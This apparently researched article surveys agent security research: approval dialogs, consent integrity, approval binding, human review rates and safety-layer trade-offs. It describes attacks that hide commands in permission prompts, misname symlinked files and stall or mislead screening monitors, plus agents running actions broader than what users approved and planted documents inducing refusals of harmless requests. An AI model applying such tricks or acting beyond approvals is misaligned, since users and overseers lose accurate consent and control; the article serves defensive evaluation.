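Wu and colleagues also replaced auto mode's screening step in Claude Code with Caper, keeping the same agent. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage and from 14.8% to 10.0% on 682 more varied coding tasks. Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, so the 62.7% and 14.8% figures don't measure auto mode with Anthropic's own model.

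Caper cuts off the network because it can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, such as a sent message. An attacker's words can still reach the judge, because Caper's report also quotes changes to small text files and the judge normally reads shortened tool outputs as well. Caper instructs the judge to treat all of this as evidence and not to follow any instructions in it. Wu and colleagues didn't test that safeguard against an attacker who writes text aimed at the judge.

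## When a person approves something other than what runs

When a screening model can't decide, or a product doesn't have one, the user decides. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual actions while the agent works.

The request usually appears in a dialog with a short description and yes and no buttons. Suppose the finance office's assistant displays "Pay the approved travel refund, £240" and the employee clicks yes. The employee has agreed to a sentence that the assistant wrote. The click is evidence of consent to the payment only if that sentence describes the payment accurately. If an email has misled the assistant about the account number or the approval, the same error will appear in the dialog. An attacker with more control over the assistant could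 have it describe one payment and make another.

### Lies-in-the-Loop

The software security company Checkmarx demonstrated this problem on Claude Code in September 2025. Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* describes how text planted in a public bug report led the agent to request permission to run a command the attacker had chosen. Harmless text filled the visible part of the dialog, and a user had to scroll a long way to see the command. Every developer in the test approved the request. Checkmarx doesn't say how many there were, and it notes that the agent did not respond the same way every time.

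Checkmarx's follow-up post, *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, found that an attacker could also influence the one-line summary that Claude Code attaches to a dialog. It reported a related weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which displayed formatting codes inside a command as if they were part of the interface. In that demonstration, the false display appeared only after the user had answered, so it could not have changed the user's decision.

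Both companies declined to treat the reports as vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that "users are responsible for carefully reviewing all permission prompts", including by scrolling up to read the whole text. Microsoft said the behaviour required several unusual steps by the user and didn't reproduce reliably. It also said its products rely on people reviewing and trusting the code they choose to run. Microsoft passed the report to its engineers as a suggestion for making the display clearer.

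### GhostApproval

In July 2026 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a different fault in six coding agents. *GhostApproval* concerns symbolic links, which are files that only point to another file. A downloaded project can contain a link with a harmless name that leads to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. When an agent edits the link, it changes the sensitive file. Programmers have known about this hazard for decades, and the usual precaution is to check where a path really leads before writing to it.

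| Product | What Wiz observed | Vendor's response when Wiz published |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Changed the file, then offered to undo the change | Fixed |
| Cursor | Asked permission using the link's harmless name | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | Asked permission using the link's harmless name | Fixed |
| Claude Code | Asked permission using the harmless name, although the agent had identified the real target | Rejected the report |
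| Windsurf | Changed the file, then asked whether to accept the change | Acknowledged the report, no fix |
| Augment | Read and changed files without asking | Acknowledged the report, no fix |

The Claude Code case shows that a dialog may include little of what the agent has worked out. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the file was really a configuration file from outside the project, but the dialog showed only the harmless-looking name when it requested approval for the edit. In Amazon Q and Windsurf, even an accurate dialog would have appeared too late.

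Amazon thanked Wiz and said that its fix would install automatically for most customers. Anthropic told Wiz that the case was outside its threat model (the attacks a product is meant to resist) because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and wanted the edit. Anthropic also said, as SecurityWeek reported, that it had already added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, which shipped on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz reported the case. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Both accounts can be true only if the early warning didn't cover the case that Wiz tested, and neither company explains the discrepancy. Wiz agrees that versions 2.1.173 and later warn the user.

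### Whether trusting a folder accepts the risk

Anthropic's position has some merit. A program running on a programmer's own machine can't protect them from every project they download, and asking them to vouch for a folder leaves the decision to the person who chose it. If users could approve a command and later blame the tool for running it, it would be unclear where a vendor's responsibility ended.

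The argument works better against Checkmarx than against Wiz. Checkmarx's dialog contained the dangerous command, so a patient reader could have refused it. Wiz's dialogs left out the fact that mattered, so the user would have had to inspect the file separately, with no hint that this was necessary. Wiz argues that such consent is formally present but empty, and notes that Amazon, Google and Cursor all chose to fix the problem.

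Trusting the folder doesn't mean the user has approved every later edit either. Users grant that trust at the start of a session, often before reading what the folder contains. If it covered every later edit, there would be no need to ask about edits separately. The edit prompt is for cases where general trust in the folder isn't enough, and it works only if it names the file that will change.

### Consent integrity

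Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, defines the property that these dialogs lacked and calls it consent integrity. A system has it if every consequential action meets four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering.** A trusted program outside the agent, called a mediator, produces what the person sees. It works from the action itself and not from the agent's description.
2. **Faithfulness.** The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data is going or whether the action destroys something permanently, even when the command disguises them.
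3. **A trusted path.** The question and the answer travel over a channel that the agent can't write to, cover up or answer.
4. **Binding.** No action other than the one displayed can run under the approval.

GhostApproval shows the difference between the first two conditions. A mediator could have copied the file name exactly from the requested edit and still misled the user, because the name belonged to a link. Faithfulness requires the mediator to follow the link and display the real target.

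Weng adapted the idea from an older rule for digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign". A digital signature commits the signer to the exact contents of a file. If the screen displays something else, the signer has committed to text they never read. Hardware wallets, small devices that authorise cryptocurrency payments, address this with their own screen. A secure chip sends the payment details directly to that screen, so malicious software on the user's computer can't alter them on the way.

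The rule is harder to follow for agents than for wallets, for two reasons. A wallet uses a trusted component to display the payment, but in most agents an attacker may have compromised the component that writes the description. A payment also consists of only an amount and a recipient, which a person can understand with little help. A command may run a script that runs another program, and its text may reveal almost nothing about the result. The mediator therefore has to interpret the command, and no interpreter can handle every program.

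Weng therefore settles for a weaker guarantee. When the mediator can't interpret an action, it must label the action uninspectable and never present it as safe. Neither version ensures that the person understands an accurate display.

### What the prototype caught

Weng's prototype interprets commands, displays the result and binds the approval to the action. It doesn't implement the trusted path, and it assumes that the agent can't bypass the mediator. Weng tested it on two public collections compiled by others. The first documents ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng derived 1,330 commands from it. The second contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The figure for specific dangers among the ordinary commands is derived from the other two figures by subtraction.

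| Prototype's response | Known abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Asked, naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asked, marking the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |

The prototype flagged 90.0% of the abuses, but it labeled most of them only as "not understood". It gave the same label to an even larger share of ordinary commands, so the label is almost no help in judging whether a command is dangerous. Warnings that name a specific danger are more useful, since they appeared over three times as often on abuses as on ordinary commands.

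The prototype let through a larger share of the abuses than of the ordinary commands. The choice of programs probably explains this. The abuses involve 478 programs, many of them common enough for the prototype to trust, while the ordinary examples cover 6,503 tools, most of which it doesn't recognise. The ordinary examples also give a rare tool the same weight as one that programmers use all day, so someone who works with a few familiar tools would probably see the uninspectable label less than 87.0% of the time.

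Both figures depend on a trust list. The prototype allows a command without a prompt only if it uses a trusted tool and the analysis finds no danger. Adding a tool to the list stops the prompts for its everyday uses, which lowers the 87.0%. But an attacker can also use the tool in ways the analysis doesn't detect, which raises the 10.0%. An empty list would prevent any abuse from passing silently, but the user would have to approve nearly everything.

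Better analysis can improve the trade-off without removing it. Weng cut the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%, mainly by making the prototype detect changes outside the project folder. Reducing them much further would probably require monitoring programs as they run, as Caper does.

Weng also wrote 22 attacks modelled on Lies-in-the-Loop, and the prototype caught them all. As Weng points out, this result deserves little weight because the same person wrote the attacks and the defence. An earlier version of the prototype had scored perfectly on its author's own tests while missing common abuses of trusted tools.

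### What to tie an approval to

Weng's fourth condition requires an approval to cover one exact action, but designers still have to decide what makes two actions the same. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) studied cases in which Claude Code ran something broader than the approval appeared to cover. The agent was doing ordinary work in environments Wang had prepared, with no attacker involved. Wang then designed a token, a cryptographic record that ties an approval to the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, permitted scope and expiry time. A separate program checks the token before an action runs.

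| Gap between the approval and the action | Runs in which it occurred | Effect of the token |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | Stopped all |
| A later session used an earlier approval | 20 of 20 | Stopped all |
| An approved test command read a file that the approval didn't mention | 20 of 20 | Stopped none |
| An approved command to save changes also saved an unrelated edit | 9 of 20 | Stopped one |
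| An approved command name started a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |

The token works when one of the recorded details changes, such as the agent or the session, but fails when all the details match and the command does more than its text suggests. In the fourth row, the user had approved the exact command, but a script in the project ran automatically and added other edits. The agent, session and arguments were all as approved, so there was no mismatch for the token to detect.

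These rates depend on what Wang counted as going beyond an approval. Someone who clicks "always allow" may well want the permission to last into later sessions, and Wang says the study stipulates the stricter reading. The session test also simulated the earlier approval by writing it into the settings. The rates therefore show how Claude Code's rules behave in these prepared situations, but are weak evidence of how often users would object.

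Wang also checked the descriptions that Claude Code writes for its dialogs. In two of 20 runs, the description didn't name the file that the command touched, although nobody was trying to hide it.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) borrows a rule from European payment law called dynamic linking. The code that authorises an online payment must be tied to the amount and recipient the payer saw, and changing either invalidates the code. In the paper's design, a gateway on a separate machine puts the agent's proposed call into a standard form and generates the approval card from it. The user's phone signs a digest, or fingerprint, of the call, and the gateway runs only the stored call. Each approval expires and can be used only once.

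They call this "effect binding", but by "effect" they mean the complete call, including every argument. The call largely determines what happens for an email or a bank transfer, but not for a command that starts other programs, so this design would have the same problem with the hidden script as Wang's token.

Existing products often lack even the simpler protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software systems that run agents. They could measure binding in eight of them, and in four of those, something could change the action after approval. They could measure flooding in seven, and none of those limited how many requests an agent could send during a run.

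Fifteen language models acted as approvers in a test of the card. In one example, a user wants to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, but refused it when they read the gateway's card, which listed both recipients. Across all the tests, the card raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

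No people took part, so these results show that the card contains the necessary information, but they don't show that a busy employee would use it. The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted dialog on the user's own computer. The design was still vulnerable to flooding, which succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

An accurate description of one action can still omit the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the detailed invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the user can see the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

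The system keeps a record, separate from the agent's account, of which files were used to make which others. Before the agent sends anything, the dialog shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and a sentence describing the combined result, with links to the evidence. In the example, the result is that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. If information is missing, the dialog shows that too.

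The proposals fit together, because each detail in an approval prevents a different error.

| What the approval covers | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Identity of the agent | A subagent acts on permission given to another agent |
| Session | An old approval authorises new work |
| Exact arguments | The recipient or amount changes after the click |
| Expiry and single use | One approval authorises a repeated payment |
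| Observed effect | A familiar command starts a script that does something else |
| Cumulative consequence | Several acceptable steps produce a forbidden result |

Software can enforce the first four by comparing records. The fifth requires running the command safely or analysing it well. The last also requires someone to interpret the user's restriction, which brings back some of the judgment that binding was meant to avoid.

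### How carefully people review

Accurate dialogs protect users only if people read them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that users of Amazon's coding agent Kiro approved 97.1% of requests during one week and started 13.4% of sessions with approvals switched off.

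A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they do read some dialogs. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

Anthropic's controlled study, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, is better evidence because the experimenters planted commands that a reviewer should have refused. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Only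 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

The dangerous command was on the screen, so this study measured inattention rather than deception. Its results suggest that a truthful display might achieve little by itself. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, although people who clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

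The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Requiring both approvals would have caught 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. An inattentive person adds little as a second check, even though a person and a model seem likely to make different mistakes.

The study has limits that favour Anthropic's product. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. The commands were plainly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. These limits probably don't account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the gap could be smaller in real work. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, stressed that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands run.

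Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

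People do much better when they expect an attack. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from an online game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that reached outside the task, for example to read stored passwords.

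Players had particular trouble judging commands that ran a named script from the project. They missed 52.5% of the dangerous ones, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run hostile code, even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt. Wiz's users lacked that information.

The game's overall miss rate doesn't predict how often programmers would miss threats at work, so the comparison between types of command is more useful. About 34% of the game's commands were threats, far more than a programmer would see, and the players had volunteered to look for them. But the time limit probably increased their errors. Many players also blocked too many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

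In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are. An agent's description can affect how risky the task feels, so a misleading description may make readers less attentive as well as misinform them.

### Whether better dialogs help

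Hossain and colleagues tested how much people's decisions improve when they have better information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and split them into four groups of 20, each of which saw a different dialog. Every volunteer judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones, for 960 decisions in all.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
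|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's restriction and full history added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence for that is weak. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last dialog than with the full history, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For harm that depended on a chain of several steps, people gave seven harmful approvals out of 30 with each of the two dialogs.

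Half of the requests were harmful, so reviewers had good reason to stay alert, and a session had only 12 decisions. Fifty prompts at 33 seconds each would take almost half an hour. Few people would keep that up through a working day, and Anthropic's testers were already catching very little after 50 prompts. Detailed dialogs are therefore practical only if rules or a screening model settle most requests first, which leaves the person dependent on what those checks pass on.

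The volunteers also saw statements of consequence that the researchers knew to be correct, but in a real system a monitor has to produce these statements. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When they used it to block actions directly, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. But if the monitor misses the connection between the invoices and the report, the dialog will show the employee an ordinary attachment going to an approved auditor.

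## Whether safety layers give attackers more to aim at

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* in its glossary as the set of points on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. Safety layers are the parts of a system that judge whether an action is safe or authorised. A screening model that reads web pages is a safety layer that adds one such point, because a stranger can write the page and the agent's next action depends on the model's judgement. Strangers' text can also reach other safety layers, such as the agent's trained caution, a rule in its standing instructions, or the person who reads its dialogs.

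A safety layer can introduce a failure that was impossible before. For example, an attacker can stall the screening model on the finance office's assistant to hold up payments, which couldn't happen without that model. But the office may still be safer with it, because a layer's effect on the whole system depends on the harm it prevents as well as the trouble it causes.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that an attacker could use a safeguard's false positives to block legitimate users. Users could remove the threat by inspecting their own software and configuration files, which suggests that the attacker first needed access to them. Agents make the attack easier because they routinely read text written by strangers.

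### Stalling a screening model

Many screening models reason in writing before they give a verdict, while the agent waits. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that text planted in a page or file can make this reasoning far longer by misleading the screening model about how much analysis the action needs.

They first tested eight models on their own, using three standard sets of agent tasks. The planted text made the models use 13 to 63 times as many tokens as harmless text of the same length did. Six earlier methods of slowing down language models increased token use to at most 1.2 times on the one model used for that comparison. They had tuned the planted text on a small open model, but it also worked on commercial ones, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash.

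If time scales with tokens, a two-second check would take between 26 and 126 seconds. An agent that needs 20 such checks normally waits 40 seconds for them. If the planted text stays in its context throughout, it would wait between about nine and 42 minutes. This conversion probably overstates the delay a little, because in a test that measured both tokens and time for the same action, 18.4 times the tokens took 14.4 times as long.

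Zhou and colleagues then attacked four complete agent systems. Their summary describes peak increases of 18 to 148 times as delays, but the detailed results show that two of these are increases in token count.

| System | Type of agent | Peak increase | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Several agents working together | 148 times | Delay |
| BrowserGym | Web browsing | 131 times | Delay |
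| OpenHands | Coding | 36 times | Tokens |
| OSWorld | Desktop control | 18 times | Tokens |

Typical delays were much shorter than these peaks. In LangGraph, checks took about ten times as long on average when the planted text arrived in a tool output. In BrowserGym, the average check rose from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds. The 131-fold figure comes from a single online checkout, whose checks took 22 minutes in total.

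The OSWorld result needs a larger correction because its screening model had learned to give short verdicts, and planted text alone did not make it produce long output. As well as planting text, the researchers had to force the model to keep writing past its normal stopping point. An outsider who can only plant text can't do that, so the result is better evidence that training screening models to be brief helps than that the attack works.

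### Agents that share a checker

A slow check can also delay agents that never read the planted text. Suppose ten agents share a checker that handles one action at a time and normally takes two seconds per action, so it clears ten in 20 seconds. If one agent has read a planted page and its check takes 126 seconds, clearing all ten takes 144 seconds, and any agent behind it in the queue has to wait.

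Zhou and colleagues studied a LangGraph system in which four worker agents shared one checker. A single check took more than 12 minutes, the other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and throughput fell by 23.3%. Running several checks in parallel would probably limit the slowdown, though at a higher cost, but the researchers did not test this.

The attack also depends on what the screening model reads. In these experiments, the screening models received web pages, files or messages from other agents. Withholding tool outputs from the screening model, as Claude Code's auto mode does, should therefore make both stalling and persuasion harder.

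### Remedies and time limits

An injection detector missed the planted text. It rated the text less than 0.1% likely to be an injection, because the text is fluent and contains none of the commands usually found in injections.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that a more capable screening model would do worse because it would follow the planted text more faithfully, but their results don't clearly support this. In the browser test, the same text slowed GPT-4o mini's checks by a factor of 27.6, but those of DeepSeek R1, a model built for reasoning, by a factor of only 6.9. None of the models they tested is among the strongest of late 2026, so it is still unclear whether a current model would recognise the trick.

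The most practical remedy is a limit on tokens or time, which caps the delay. The designer still has to decide whether to allow or block the action when a check reaches the limit without a verdict. The researchers compared both defaults on ten shopping tasks in BrowserGym, with a limit of 30 seconds per check.

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 |
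| Attack, fail open at the limit | 6 of 10 |
| Attack, fail closed at the limit | 3 of 10 |

Differences of one or two tasks could easily be chance, so the records of individual actions are more informative. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions. When it failed open, the agent entered payment details and placed an order even though ten of its checks had timed out. The user had asked for that order, so it did no harm, but an unauthorised payment could have gone through in the same way.

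Zhou and colleagues are too pessimistic in concluding that the attacker wins whichever default the designer chooses, because one outcome can do more harm than the other. The finance office can pay a delayed refund tomorrow, but it may never recover money sent to a thief. A designer can therefore let searches go ahead after a timeout and hold payments until somebody has reviewed them.

Failing closed isn't always the cautious choice. If an agent is trying to cancel a stolen password, blocking the agent helps the thief. If every stalled check goes to a human reviewer, an attacker can stall checks to flood the reviewer with prompts. The right default depends on the action and on how much attention the reviewer has left.

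### Blocking honest work

A layer that reaches a verdict on time can still be tricked into refusing something harmless. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* measured this for models that answer questions using documents found by a search. For each question, the experimenters planted one document that falsely presented the subject as dangerous or legally restricted, to make answering seem unsafe or improper.

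The tests covered nine models and three sets of 200 questions, counting only questions that a model answered when there was no attack. Although an injection detector screened the new documents before they entered the collection, the models declined to answer in 62.1% of cases on average, compared with 37.1% for the best earlier attack method in each setting.

Adding a second step to check whether each refusal was justified lowered the attack's success rate only from 76.3% to 75.9% with GPT-5.2 on one set of questions. The second step read the same planted document, which supplied a plausible reason for refusing. Rewording the user's question lowered the rate from 68.5% to 43.8% on another set but had almost no effect on the other two. Scanning every retrieved document with the detector made things slightly worse on two of the three sets. The researchers suggest that such filters can discard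 genuine documents and keep the planted one.

These results are for question answering, so they don't show how often a similar document would stop an agent from paying a refund. The study also had no comparison with models that lack safety training. Some of the refusals may reflect ordinary trust in documents, since a careful person might also decline to discuss a record after reading a convincing notice that it was sealed.

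False alarms can also happen when nobody is attacking. Some guardrails estimate how strongly outside text influenced a proposed action, because an injected action should depend more on that text than on the user's request. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influence Is Not Authority* that legitimate actions often depend on outside text too. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent has to look it up with a banking tool. The user authorised the payment, but it still depends on the tool's output.

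In 24 pairs of test cases, the only difference was whether the user or a legitimate tool supplied such a value. In every pair, both scoring models rated the authorised action as more like an attack when the value came from the tool. On average, this harmless change shifted the score about twice as far as replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. A threshold lenient enough to flag no authorised actions caught only 25.0% of the unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other.

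An attacker can make such false alarms more likely. Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that finds the most influential text and judges it against written rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged four of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, AgentWatcher flagged all 48 actions. An attacker might therefore be able to stop a legitimate payment by planting an instruction, even one that the agent would have ignored. The experiment recorded only the flags, so it does not show how often a flag would ultimately stop a payment.

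### A rule that attackers can satisfy

A safety rule that helps against attackers who don't know about it can make an agent more vulnerable to those who do. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, found an example in a phishing detection experiment, where an email agent decided whether to open or block the link in each message.

Litvak tested 11 models, each with ten different system prompts (standing instructions). Each combination handled the same 2,000 synthetic emails, for 220,000 decisions in all. Half the emails were legitimate, and the other half were phishing attempts containing real malicious links from public lists.

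One prompt told the model to rely mainly on whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. This rule is sensible for ordinary phishing, where the two usually differ, but 73 of the phishing emails satisfied it because the attacker controlled a domain and used it for both. The table compares results for this prompt and one that gave no particular rule, averaged over the models.

| Prompt | Ordinary phishing caught | Phishing that satisfied the rule caught |
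|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Domain-matching rule | 84.6% | 43.1% |

The rule replaced better judgment the models already had. In their longer explanations of the emails they missed, models often cited the matching domains as evidence of legitimacy. In about a tenth of those explanations, the model noticed something suspicious but followed the rule anyway.

Whether the rule makes the agent safer overall depends on how many attackers satisfy it. Let s be the share of phishing emails that do. The percentages caught are

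with the rule: 84.6 − 41.5s

with the plain prompt: 54.9 + 26.3s

The prompt with the rule and the plain prompt catch the same share of phishing emails when about 44% of those emails satisfy the rule. Above 44%, the plain prompt catches more. In Litvak's set, 7.3% satisfied the rule, so adding it raised the share caught from about 57% to 82%. An attacker who knew the rule would make every email satisfy it, and the plain prompt would then catch more of them.

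The rule's false alarm rate also depends on the mix of emails. It blocked about 8% of the legitimate emails in the main test, where 98.4% had matching domains. But real offices often send links to outside services, such as shared documents or video calls. On 100 extra legitimate emails with such links, GPT-4o mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%.

Litvak then wrote a revised prompt that let models override a domain match if something else looked wrong. Ten of the 11 models caught more of the 73 difficult emails with it, but the share of legitimate emails they blocked varied widely. GPT-4o mini went from catching 30.1% of the difficult emails to 76.7% and blocked 8.2% of legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 98.6% but blocked 51.9% of legitimate emails.

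In a final test, three models were given ten emails they had already missed with the revised prompt, and each missed seven to nine of them again. This is evidence that the mistakes are repeatable, but it doesn't show how often the prompt fails in general, because Litvak chose emails on which it had failed. In their explanations, some models called an unfamiliar domain "established" with no way to check, which supports Litvak's suggestion to add outside evidence such as the domain's age.

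### The argument for safety layers

The argument for adding layers assumes that attackers look for an unprotected part of the system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* states this formally. If a defence reads only one kind of input, it can't detect an attack that appears only in another. For instance, a filter on incoming emails can't detect a false note written directly into the agent's memory. This is almost true by definition. It shows that a single check isn't enough, but not that any particular extra check is worth adding.

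The argument also depends on the added layer catching some failures that the rest of the system misses, and there is good evidence that layers often do. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail raised the scores of all six models tested by 2.8 to 7.7 points. For one model, it turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and left most correct behaviour unchanged. *ChannelGuard* (2026) reports that a filter on tool outputs blocked every tool-poisoning attack in its tests across five agent models. However, reworded attacks got past the system's filters, so the perfect score holds only for the wording tested.

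Finally, a safety layer's own failures must do less harm than the failures it prevents. This premise is the hardest to defend in general. Delaying a refund by two minutes does little harm compared with the theft it stops, but an office will probably soon switch off a monitor that blocks half of its legitimate payments. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that a guard that reads more kinds of input also refuses more harmless requests, which gives attackers another way to deny service.

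### The argument against them

The opposing argument starts from the premise that a layer has to interpret text, some of which attackers can write. This is true of most screening models and of human reviewers, but not of a fixed rule such as a payment limit, so the argument applies mainly to layers that read free text from strangers.

The next premise is that attackers can make such a layer fail to their advantage. The experiments on stalling, planted risks and phishing support it well.

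The whole system is less safe only if the new failures outweigh the protection, and the evidence on that is mixed. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) ran one of the more direct tests in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents with different roles operated the plant while an attacker sent them messages over up to ten turns. An attack succeeded if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions, such as those that keep a reactor under control, so no model had to judge whether harm had occurred.

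The same set of guardrails lowered attack success on GPT-5.4 mini, by 16.7 points in one comparison and 11.1 in another, but raised it by 9.8 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding an agent that advised on safety lowered success from 20.8% to 1.4% with one model and raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% with the other. These percentages are consistent with 72 attack sessions per condition. If so, the rise is seven more successes and could be chance, while the fall from 15 successes to one almost certainly isn't. The attacks were fixed in advance, and some may have suited one model's weaknesses more than the other's.

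*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. The study tested a guardrail on two models against malicious instructions hidden in tool descriptions. Adding the guardrail lowered attack success from 99.7% to 84.4% with GPT-4o but raised it from 98.0% to 99.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper calls guardrails potentially "counterproductive" because of that rise. With 160 runs per model, however, the rise amounts to about three runs, so the sounder conclusion is that this guardrail hardly worked.

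In clearer cases, a protective measure makes one kind of failure more common, as with the domain-matching rule, or the injection-resistant model that sent more unauthorised replies than its base model. But a measure can do this and still improve the system. Ahad and colleagues found both effects in AttriGuard, which checks whether an agent would still propose an action if outside text influenced it less. In the version they tested, some of AttriGuard's interventions caused the agent's next tool calls to skip the usual check, a failure that could not have occurred without the defence. This happened in 18 of 168 consequential calls, and two of the 18 carried out the planted instructions.

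Yet when the outside text conflicted with the user's request, unauthorised outcomes fell from 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard to 2.9% with it. Users got their intended result in 54.3% of runs without it and 67.1% with it, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that users under attack would lose more of their authorised results with the defence than without it. AttriGuard blocked legitimate actions in nine cases, and the user lost the intended result in all of them. But in 12 of the 13 cases where it blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user had asked.

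### A fair comparison

A fair test would run the same system with and without the safety layer on the same tasks, then compare the best attack on each version. The attacker should know which version they face and be able to adapt to it, because an attack that works best on an unprotected agent may work poorly on a protected one, and the layer may offer new options such as stalling. Running both versions also avoids crediting the layer with stopping attacks that the agent would have refused anyway.

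An evaluation of a safety layer should count harm allowed, legitimate work blocked and time lost, both under attack and in ordinary use. Auto mode's low false alarm rate, for example, was measured on ordinary work, where nobody was trying to cause false alarms.

Let H be the number of harmful outcomes per 100 tasks, W the number of legitimate tasks lost and D the total delay. Let the subscript 0 mean without the layer and 1 mean with it, and let c be the cost of one unit of each. The layer is worth having if

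(H₀ − H₁) × c_H > (W₁ − W₀) × c_W + (D₁ − D₀) × c_D

On the same 200 inputs, attacks succeeded 16% of the time without the AgentWatcher monitor and never with it, but the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 28%. For every 100 tasks, the monitor therefore prevented 16 successful attacks but left 32 more tasks unfinished. Leaving delay aside, it is worth using on such inputs if a successful attack does more than twice as much harm as an unfinished task. That might be true for bank transfers but not for restaurant bookings. If attacks are much rarer in daily use and the monitor still blocks as much work, each attack would have to be far more harmful to justify using it.

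None of these studies meets the whole standard.

| Study | With and without the layer | Attacker adapts to the layer | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | No | Partly, using a stand-in model | Blocked work, delay |
| *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* | No | Partly, using a stand-in model | Blocked work |
| Litvak | Yes | Partly, using emails that satisfy the rule | Harm, blocked work |
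| Ahad and colleagues | Yes | No | Harm, blocked work |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No | Harm |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Harm |

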